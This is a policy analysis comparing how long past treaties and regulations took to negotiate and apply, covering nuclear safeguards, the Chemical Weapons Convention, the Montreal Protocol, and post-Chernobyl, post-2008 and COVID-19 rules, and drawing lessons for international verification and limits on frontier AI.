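Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in October 1969 and accepted safeguards. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that it had been running a large nuclear weapons programme. Part of the work was done at Tuwaitha, which IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. The IAEA inspectors had checked the declared material in the declared buildings, as the 1971 rules required, but had no routine right to inspect neighbouring buildings. Fischer calls these limits on inspectors' access crucial.

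The board approved a remedy, the model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A country that adopts it must tell the agency about its stocks of uranium and plutonium and about activities such as uranium mining, relevant research and centrifuge manufacture. Inspectors can visit other buildings on a nuclear site, usually at a day's notice, and take swabs to check for traces of undeclared work.

Each government has to agree to the protocol separately. Australia's came into force in December 1997, about six years after the discovery, and the European Union members' protocols followed in 2004. This is the shortest lead time in the table, and conditions were exceptionally good because the IAEA already existed, had trained inspectors and had just failed in a way that nobody could deny.

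Governments limited inspections in 1971 to win over reluctant countries, and learnt only 20 years later what Iraq had hidden as a result. A similar delay would outlast a five-to-ten-year takeoff. If an AI treaty let inspectors see only declared data centres, governments might discover an undeclared one only after its operators had finished the work they built it for.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

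The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them, and there were no inspections. In March 1984 UN experts confirmed that Iran had suffered chemical attacks in its war with Iraq. A month later US Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would ban the weapons altogether.

Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating forum in Geneva, met for 26 sessions between 1984 and 1992. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study for the Secure World Foundation, traces preparatory work on the treaty back to the 1960s. For some 30 years before the ban took effect, several governments had scientists working on how to verify it. From 1988, governments also rehearsed inspections at chemical plants in their own countries. The end of the Cold War then removed most political obstacles.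 In May 1991 Bush, by now president, gave up the American claim to a right to retaliate with chemical weapons, and the negotiators finished the text the following year.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification. Hungary was the 65th country to ratify, on 31 October 1996, so the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. Ratification took about two years longer than most people expected. Bennett finds this reasonable, because governments have to do more when they join a treaty with intrusive inspections.

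#### How inspectors check a civilian industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals by purpose, so a company may make them for peaceful uses, in quantities that suit those uses. An outright ban on making certain chemicals would have been simple to write but unworkable, because industry needs some of the chemicals that can be used as weapons or to make them. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and dyes, is one chemical step from mustard gas. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics.

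Inspectors use three lists, called schedules, to decide where to look. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, along with a few chemicals very close to them. A country may keep at most one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that have some civilian uses, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Inspectors can also visit plants that make other organic chemicals but could switch to making weapons.

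A company whose factory makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year reports this to a national authority, which passes the declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. If the factory makes more than 200 tonnes, the OPCW can select it for inspection and send a small team with five days' notice. The inspectors compare the declaration with the factory's records and equipment, and check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. A plant that handles large amounts of a Schedule 2 chemical gets only 48 hours' notice.

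Vaynman and Volpe describe how chemical companies, worried about their trade secrets, pressed for limits on the inspectors. The convention therefore allows "managed access", which lets a company cover equipment or switch off a screen if it finds another way to show that it is obeying the rules. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, declared or not, at very short notice. No government did so in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, but nobody knows how well one would work against a country that resisted.

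#### Why the inspectors were ready

The first inspections began in June 1997, only weeks after the convention entered into force, because much of the work had started four years earlier. A preparatory commission first met in The Hague in February 1993, a month after the signing ceremony. Its staff wrote manuals, designed declaration forms, chose equipment, and recruited and trained inspectors. The convention was to enter into force 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification, which gave them a firm date to work towards. Governments had to send in their first declarations within 30 days of entry into force, and the inspectors set out soon afterwards.

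The IAEA also had a preparatory commission, but its inspectors didn't start work until five years after the statute came into force. Its members had founded the agency before agreeing on what inspectors could do. The chemical negotiators settled that question in the treaty itself, which has a long annex on inspection procedures. The treaty took longer to negotiate as a result, but it could be applied much faster.

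Destroying the weapons took far longer than starting the inspections. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and were supposed to destroy them within ten years, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, 26 years after the treaty took effect, which completed the destruction of all *declared* stockpiles. Syria joined in 2013 and declared an arsenal, but its government later used chemical weapons. Bennett also lists the nerve agent attacks by North Korea in Malaysia and by Russia in Britain as violations.

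### What makes an arms treaty possible

Bennett interviewed 21 negotiators, officials and researchers, and compared ten treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The main finding is that most treaties take years or decades to prepare. Officials and scientists work out definitions and inspection methods without knowing whether anyone will ever need them. A war, a disaster or a change of leader then makes an agreement possible, and diplomats use whatever definitions and methods are ready.

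Such an event opens what the first section calls an intervention window, and earlier work determines how much governments can do before it closes. Bennett thought in January 2025 that there might be no new arms control treaties for five to ten years. The study still argues for continuing the technical work, because the last major opening, in the late 1980s, came suddenly.

Inspections make a treaty harder to conclude, because they are complicated, expensive and uncomfortable for armed forces, but they also tend to make it work better. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, because several of the countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Its preparatory commission built much of the monitoring network anyway, and Bennett counts only India, Pakistan and North Korea as having tested nuclear weapons since then. Verification can therefore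 start without legal force, if enough governments are willing to pay for it.

Bennett associates mixed civil and military use most strongly with failure. The study relies heavily on Vaynman and Volpe for this finding, so the two should not count as separate confirmations. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspections create a conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets. If military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is everywhere, whatever they see will reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe say a technology with both problems is in the "dead zone", where they place five technologies, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Of the five, only biotechnology has an arms control treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspections.

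As a technology changes, it can also move closer to the zone or further from it. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of ballistic missiles, partly because their space programmes used the same rockets and launch pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets still stood on open pads. Each side could tell them apart from a distance, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections.

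Bennett's findings are better evidence of how successful treaties came about than of how often attempts succeed. The ten treaties were chosen partly for their wide membership, good compliance and reduction of harm, and the interviewees could name hardly any proposals that had died early. The Chemical Weapons Convention is also hard to fit into any simple rule. It covers dual-use chemicals and requires intrusive inspections, yet nearly every country is a member. Bennett's interviewees called its existence "nothing short of a miracle", and Bennett credits exceptional timing, the support of several powerful governments and a taboo that went back to 1925.

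### How far AI resembles these cases

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are common, and so are objections to them. In Hatz's review, critics point out that software is harder to track than uranium, that private companies dominate AI research, and that AI changes faster than international institutions can respond. They also say that governments lack the agreement about AI's risks that they had about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

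This last contrast is weaker than it looks, because governments agreed that the bomb was terrible and the Baruch Plan still failed. The IAEA carried out its first inspection 17 years after Hiroshima. A shared fear of AI would not by itself lead governments to accept inspections. The objection about speed is more serious, because a five-to-ten-year takeoff would be shorter than most of the lead times in the table.

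The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a different weakness as a model for AI. Boudreaux, whose work Hatz discusses, argues that it became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no similar understanding about AI, and each may still hope to win the race. A treaty that let today's leaders keep their most capable systems but denied them to other countries could also cause the kind of resentment that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has caused among countries without the bomb.

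The partial test ban suggests that a treaty can avoid the problem of inspection by banning only what outsiders can detect. Vaynman and Volpe recommend something similar for AI, with rules on behaviour instead of capabilities. Governments might, for example, ban certain AI-enabled attacks. But outsiders can detect a forbidden act only after it happens, which is little help if the act is irreversible. Such a treaty could also repeat the problem with underground tests. During a takeoff, the most consequential work would happen out of sight in laboratories and data centres, and a ban on visible behaviour would let it continue.

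The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for AI in one respect, because its inspectors deal with private companies that make useful products, have secrets to protect and could in principle use the same equipment to make chemical weapons. Managed access shows that such companies can accept inspections. The military comparison is much less encouraging. Chemical weapons can harm the army that uses them, and most governments had better weapons by 1993. Bennett finds that governments hardly ever give up a weapon they still consider valuable, and many governments expect AI to be the basis of future military and economic power.

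If a factory diverts a tonne of thiodiglycol, it has a tonne less to sell, and inspectors can look for the shortfall. But copying an AI model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learnt, leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

Whether AI can be inspected depends largely on what inspectors would need to see. Vaynman and Volpe expect international controls on military AI to fail, because a military system may look just like a civilian one until someone examines its inner workings, which no government will permit. Baker, another author in Hatz's review, thinks that if governments concentrate on chips, the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Vaynman and Volpe's results do not rule this out, because they left components such as microprocessors out of their data and so did not test whether countries could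 agree to limit them. Inspectors could count chips, but verifying what the chips are doing is a separate problem.

Baker's conclusion also depends on people developing the methods in advance. Suppose a five-year takeoff starts in 2027 and an AI treaty enters into force in 2029, which would be extraordinarily quick. If governments then took as long to agree on what inspectors may do as they did with the IAEA, the first inspection would take place in 2034, two years after the takeoff ended. If they had settled the procedures and trained the inspectors beforehand, as they did for chemical weapons, inspections could begin in the summer of 2029.

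## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Every country has ratified it (Ozone Secretariat, 2018). Governments signed it thirteen years after chemists gave the first warning, but it often serves as a model of quick action because the signing came about two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer.

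### From the first warning to the first limits

Most of the damage came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they are safe to handle. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper arguing that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere because nothing near the ground breaks them down. Ultraviolet light there splits them and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and is left unchanged, so it can destroy thousands more. This was a theory, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

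The United States acted on the theory anyway, banning CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Spray cans were an easy place to start because companies could switch to other propellants. Canada and the Nordic countries also restricted CFCs early. Other large producers, including Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union, opposed international limits, and the use of CFCs in refrigeration and foam kept growing.

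On 22 March 1985, after three years of talks, governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to share research and to take "appropriate measures", but set no limit on any chemical. The delegates agreed to keep negotiating about CFCs and aimed to finish a protocol in 1987.

Two months later, the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), the readings were so extreme that the team at first blamed its instruments. NASA's satellites had recorded the same losses, but quality-control software had flagged the data as errors, and they had stayed in an archive for years.

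Governments signed the protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. Its first limit froze CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989.

| Date | When | What happened | Years since the ozone hole report | Years since the 1974 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | May 1985, or June 1974 | Scientists report the hole, or first warn about CFCs | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | September 1987 | Governments sign the protocol | 2.3 | 13.2 |
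| Entry into force | January 1989 | The protocol becomes binding | 3.6 | 14.5 |
| Operation | July 1989 | The freeze on CFCs begins | 4.1 | 15.0 |

The often-cited two years run from the report of the ozone hole to the signing of the Protocol. The lead time runs until the Protocol took effect, four years after that report and fifteen years after the 1974 paper. Fifteen is arguably the fairer figure, because the American ban and the talks that led to the Vienna Convention both grew out of the 1974 theory. When the hole was reported, governments already had a decade of research and a convention to build on. The hole's influence is also easy to overstate, since delegates had chosen 1987 as their target before they knew about it, and scientists had not yet established that CFCs were the cause when the Protocol was signed.

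### How governments tightened the limits

The 1987 protocol was fairly weak. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* reproduces the original control measures, which required richer countries to cut CFC consumption by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. But the 50% cut would apply automatically unless two thirds of the members, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

Lawyers call the Vienna Convention a framework convention, in which governments first agree on general duties, regular meetings and scientific reviews, and later add protocols with specific limits. This let governments sign the convention in 1985 while they still disagreed about CFCs. By 1987 they had an institution through which to negotiate which chemicals to cut and by what percentage.

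The protocol's most unusual feature is the "adjustment", which lets members tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers without any new ratification. Normally each country must ratify a change to a treaty, and a country that doesn't can carry on as before. A proposed adjustment must circulate for at least six months before a meeting, and members must try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide. In 1987 this majority also had to represent at least half of all consumption. The current text in the Ozone Secretariat's treaty pages instead requires separate majorities of developing countries and of the rest. The decision binds all members, including those who voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the United Nations sends formal notice.

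| Meeting | Adopted | In force | Limits on CFCs in richer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | September 1987 | January 1989 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| London | June 1990 | March 1991 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen | November 1992 | September 1993 | 75% cut from 1994, complete phase-out by 1996 |

The London cuts became binding in just over eight months, based on the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen cuts took ten months, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), and a further round in 1995 took eight, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1995). Ratifying an ordinary amendment takes much longer. The one adopted in London to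 bring new chemicals under the treaty took more than two years to enter into force.

The consolidated text of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires richer countries to cut CFC consumption to zero from 1 January 1996, except for uses the members agree are essential. Governments went from a freeze to a near-total ban in six and a half years, although in 1987 they had promised only to halve consumption by the end of the century.

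### Why companies and poorer countries went along

A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were close to having substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits once it expected to profit from selling the replacements. Its customers had no particular need for CFCs, since refrigerators could keep food just as cold with another gas. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the protocol to cut those too.

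Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. A government that stayed out to protect its producers would therefore lose export markets, and one that stayed out to keep using CFCs would lose suppliers.

Developing countries had used few CFCs and did not want to pay for a problem that others had caused. They received a grace period of about ten years, so their phase-out of CFCs ended in 2010, and from 1991 a fund covered the extra cost of switching. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* stresses that poorer countries still had binding commitments with deadlines. The fund is still running. The Ozone Secretariat reports that members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

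The treaty has no inspectors. Governments report their own production and trade, and scientists can check the totals because the gases end up in the air. At Kigali the members discussed HFC-23, a greenhouse gas whose measured level in the atmosphere does not match the emissions countries report. Air samples show that somebody is emitting too much, but tracing the source is harder. The members failed to agree on new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

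### Whether the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but the ozone layer is recovering slowly because the gases stay in the air for decades. Their concentration over Antarctica peaked around 2000, eleven years after the freeze began. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 edition's projection that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

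The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, ranks the 2026 hole seventh largest in 48 years. Weather caused most of the difference. Scientists at NOAA and NASA still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century. They estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air contained as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

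The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because the negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these leaks are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that the leaks and debris from space could together delay the recovery by up to a decade.

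The ozone layer can recover even though governments acted this late, because ozone forms again naturally once the chlorine has gone. A loss of control over AI might not be reversible in this way.

### The same legal form, much more slowly

The climate treaties also began with a framework convention, which governments adopted in May 1992. The Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997, but its first limits on emissions applied only from 2008, nearly sixteen years after the convention, compared with just over four years for the ozone treaties. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and the United States left the agreement in January 2026 (Zaelke, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*).

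Climate negotiators decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. In November 2026 the annual climate conference, held in Antalya, failed to adopt its main text. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, largely blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. The EU's climate commissioner blamed "a small minority" for hijacking the process. Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026) reports that the EU will now propose changes to the consensus rule.

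Majority voting alone would probably not have made the climate treaties work like the Montreal Protocol. A country outvoted on spray cans can accept the result, but one that depends on oil exports might leave the treaty if it were outvoted on fossil fuels. IDOS's *World Ozone Day*, which argues for a fossil fuel treaty on the Montreal model, concedes that fossil fuels are harder to phase out. The climate treaties have still achieved something. The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), the draft that failed in Antalya, puts expected warming at about 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their current plans, compared with more than 4°C in some projections from before the Paris Agreement.

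### What an agreement on frontier AI could copy

The legal form is the easiest part to copy. The Council of Europe has had a framework convention on AI since 2024. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for another, with nine possible protocols, and Singapore proposed one under the UN in September 2026 (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). But if governments signed a new convention at the end of 2027 and moved as fast as they did after the Vienna Convention, the first limit would apply in early 2032.

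AI also has few producers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each type of equipment on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The small number of firms helps only while advanced AI needs vast numbers of specialised chips. AI companies also have less reason to cooperate than DuPont had, because they have no replacement product to sell.

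Similar trade limits could apply to AI chips. A draft treaty on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would let members sell AI chips to each other but not to outsiders. It is stricter about chipmaking machines, since a country could join, build up its own industry and then leave. Such limits would put much more pressure on a country that has to import its chips than on one that can make them. Countries would also be more tempted to stay out of an AI treaty than they were to stay out of the Montreal Protocol. A country that kept making CFCs in 1990 could hope to profit from selling cheap refrigerators, while one that kept developing AI after its rivals had stopped could hope to overtake them militarily.

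Adjustable limits would matter even more for AI than they did for CFCs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Better algorithms would keep making models more capable under a fixed cap, so members that wanted to hold AI capabilities constant would have to keep lowering the cap. Under Montreal's rules, each reduction would take at least fourteen months from proposal to legal force, if it moved as fast as the London cuts. A five-year takeoff would leave time for about four reductions in a row, and a one-year takeoff would leave time for none.

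Finke is mainly concerned with the opposite problem, how to relax the cap once AI is safer. The Montreal Protocol is little help there, because its members wanted to eliminate CFCs permanently. Finke reviewed the ozone treaties along with several arms and environmental agreements, and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. The paper recommends a fixed period of limits, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for further development. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built.

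### What AI lacks

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes Montreal's success to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and help for poorer countries, and warns that AI moves faster and involves fiercer competition. The consensus was less complete than this suggests, since governments signed in 1987 before they knew what had caused the ozone hole. Uncertainty about AI's dangers is therefore a weaker reason to wait than it may seem. The lack of a substitute is a bigger obstacle. Specialised AI could replace a general system in some work, such as reading medical scans, but a government that wants superintelligence for military or economic power will not accept such a system instead.

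An AI agreement would also need a measure of harm. The Montreal Protocol gives each gas an ozone-depleting potential relative to the common refrigerant CFC-11, which is set at 1. A tonne of CFC-115 counts as 0.6 tonnes, so a country can meet its limit by cutting whichever CFCs are easiest to replace. Nobody can measure the danger of an AI model this way. Training compute is easier to measure, but a small model that helps someone design a virus could be more dangerous than a large one that writes advertisements.

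Finke finds that more accurate tests are generally harder to verify. Members could easily check whether a date had passed, but that would not show whether AI had become safe. A panel of experts could judge safety directly, but governments might reject its verdict because they worry about different things, such as unemployment, military AI or human extinction. Ozone scientists could settle many of their disputes by measuring the ozone with a balloon, but governments could not safely wait to measure the worst outcomes of AI.

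## Rules made after disasters: Chernobyl, the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19

Governments write rules after a disaster more often than before one, and some researchers expect AI rules to come about in the same way. The Montreal Protocol is an exception, because governments agreed on it before the thinning ozone layer had done much visible harm. The speed of the response varies widely. Governments had a new treaty in force six months after the Chernobyl accident, but nearly seven years after COVID-19 became an international emergency, their pandemic treaty is still unfinished.

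| Response | Trigger | Decision | Entry into force | Operation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification treaty | April 1986: Chernobyl | September 1986 | October 1986 | October 1986: duty to report applies | 6 months |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | April 1986: Chernobyl | June 1994 | October 1996 | April 1999: first review of national reports | 13 years |
| Financial Stability Board | September 2008: Lehman Brothers fails | April 2009 | Not a treaty | June 2009: first meeting | 9 months |
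| Dodd-Frank Act: ban on banks trading for their own profit | September 2008 | July 2010 | July 2012 | July 2015 | Nearly 7 years |
| Basel III bank rules, first part | September 2008 | 2010 | January 2014 in the US and EU | In stages, 2014 to 2019 | 5 to 10 years |
| Basel III bank rules, last part | September 2008 | December 2017 | January 2025 in the EU, except for trading rules | January 2025 in the EU; not yet in the US | 16 years in the EU |
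| Pandemic Agreement | January 2020: international emergency | May 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | Nearly 7 years so far |

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not announce the accident publicly until the evening of 28 April, hours after a Swedish power station had detected radioactive particles from it. By then, neighbouring countries had lost two days in which they could have told people to stay indoors and keep cows off the grass.

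The IAEA's members met in a special session from 24 to 26 September 1986 and adopted two treaties. One obliges a country to tell others at once if it has a nuclear accident that could affect them, and to say where and when it happened. The other helps countries request and offer assistance. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), the notification treaty took effect on 27 October, thirty days after three states consented to it. The assistance treaty took effect on 26 February 1987, according to Wikipedia's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

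After Chernobyl, government experts needed only about four weeks to draft two treaties, because much of the work was already done. They drew on non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1984 and 1985 on what to report after an accident and how to organise help. The agency was nearly thirty years old and had lawyers, nuclear engineers and a headquarters in Vienna where both sides of the Cold War met routinely.

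The notification treaty also required very little of its members. Governments had to act only after an accident, and they did not have to close reactors or admit inspectors. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary. The treaty needed only three consenting states to enter into force, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65. The six-month lead time therefore makes the response look somewhat better than it was, since the treaty bound only a handful of countries at first. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

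Governments addressed the safety of reactors, as opposed to the reporting of accidents, in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which experts began drafting only in 1992. It took effect after meeting its requirement of 22 ratifications, including 17 by countries with a working reactor. Even this convention is fairly mild, because it covers only civilian nuclear power stations on land and has no inspectors. Each member writes a report on its own reactors, and the other members ask questions about it at a review meeting. The first meeting took place thirteen years after Chernobyl.

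The same accident prompted both nuclear treaties, and the same agency was behind them, but one took 26 times as long as the other. The slower treaty was broader, which probably explains much of the difference. Governments can quickly agree to warn each other, but they take far longer to agree on how each should run an industry.

### The 2008 financial crisis

Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008, and lending between banks froze around the world. Less than seven months later, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to coordinate financial regulation. The FSB was easier to create because it was largely an existing body with a new name, and because it cannot order any country to do anything. The Bank for International Settlements' press release *Financial Stability Forum re-established as the Financial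 Stability Board* (2009) describes how the older Forum gained more members and a broader mandate. The G20 endorsed a charter in September 2009, according to the FSB.

The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Congress had acted faster after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Dodd-Frank left many of the details to regulators. For example, it banned banks from trading for their own profit, but five agencies had to agree on how to distinguish such trading from buying and selling for customers. They finished in December 2013 and gave banks until July 2015 to comply.

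#### The long end of Basel III

Basel III is an international agreement on how much capital banks must have. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs its losses. A bank with €100 of loans and €5 of capital can lose up to €5 and still repay its depositors and lenders in full. Many banks had too little capital in 2008, so governments had to rescue them.

Regulators agreed on the first part of the new rules in 2010, two years after the crisis. They raised the core capital requirement from 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a buffer. This was quick for a global agreement, and again an existing institution wrote the rules. The Basel Committee of bank supervisors was founded at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, and has met several times a year since. It had already published two sets of capital rules, so its members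 could tighten a formula they all used.

The last part concerns how banks measure risk. Large banks may use their own models to do this, and they benefit from models that make their assets look safe. In December 2017, the Committee's members agreed on an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's models can reduce its capital requirement below what a standard formula would give. They also agreed on new rules for the risks banks take when they trade in financial markets. According to A&O Shearman's *Basel III finally finalized*, the Committee published these trading rules in January 2016 and planned to apply them from 2019, but postponed this to 2022 so that banks could develop their systems.

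The European Union still does not apply the trading rules in full. It has applied the rest of Basel III since January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, but had postponed the trading rules for two years, the longest delay the law allowed. In June 2026 the Commission therefore adopted a softer version to run from January 2027 to the end of 2029. It includes a multiplier that offsets the increase for banks that would otherwise need more capital. For those banks, the practical effect is close to the three-year delay described in Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). The Commission said it wanted time to see what other countries would do.

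The European Commission is also working on permanent changes. In December, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission would probably drop one planned discount. Banks were asking for a different change that would reward them for spreading their trading across several markets.

American regulators first proposed the last part of Basel III in 2023. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) says the plan went well beyond the international agreement and failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it. It would have raised core capital requirements for the affected banks by 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and a milder 2024 plan would have raised them by 9% for the largest banks. In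 March 2026 the regulators proposed a third version, which would modestly reduce requirements for large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). This version leaves out the output floor, and Wilkes's *Europe's next chore* (2026) notes that the omission gives the EU some difficult decisions about its own floor.

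Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 to expect a final vote that month. If that happens, American regulators will have finished writing their response to the 2008 crisis just over 18 years after Lehman failed.

The rules that regulators finished while the crisis was fresh have largely lasted. The Federal Reserve expects bank capital to remain substantially higher than before 2008, even after the latest changes. The rules left for later have become weaker, and each government now has a reason to wait for the others. They may have weakened partly because regulators dealt with the worst problems first, which left a weaker case for the remaining reforms. The Federal Reserve argues that it can simplify parts of the system without making banks less safe. Whatever the reason, a government that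 passes a broad AI law after a disaster and leaves the difficult details for later should expect more opposition when it returns to them.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Its members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement almost two years later, in December 2021, and adopted it on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. They finished the text only by leaving the hardest part for an annex.

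The annex is about sharing pathogens. When a dangerous new virus appears, scientists elsewhere need samples and the virus's genetic sequence to develop tests and vaccines. A poor country may supply them quickly, only for rich countries to buy all the vaccine, as largely happened in 2021. The annex would oblige countries to share samples and sequences, and would give them a claim on the resulting products. Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO a fifth of their production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Rich countries with large drug companies and poorer countries with little vaccine production disagree about how binding these exchanges should be.

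No country can sign or ratify the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex. They had hoped to adopt it in May 2026 and are now aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September they were still discussing which viruses the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases could take part, and what countries must do when they detect a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. One of the agreement's architects took the opposite view that month in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

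APA's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, who saw considerable progress in November's talks on both access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement. If they do so as quickly as the forty that WHO's tobacco treaty needed, it will enter into force in early 2029, nine years after the emergency began.

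WHO's members changed their existing rules sooner. In June 2024, they amended the International Health Regulations, which already bound nearly every country. The amendments created a new alert level for pandemics and took effect in September 2025 for every member that had not opted out. As with the ozone treaty's adjustments, skipping ratification saved time, but the amendments still came into force more than five and a half years after the emergency began.

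### Does AI governance need a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, draws lessons for AI from disasters like these. It argues that governments may be unable to agree quickly on global AI rules until a crisis makes doing nothing too damaging. It sees the United States and China as too absorbed in competition to accept binding rules. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so it gains little from one, and China will not let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training methods. The paper also argues that international institutions are too weak to put pressure on the two countries, and that regulators lack the computing power and staff to check companies' claims.

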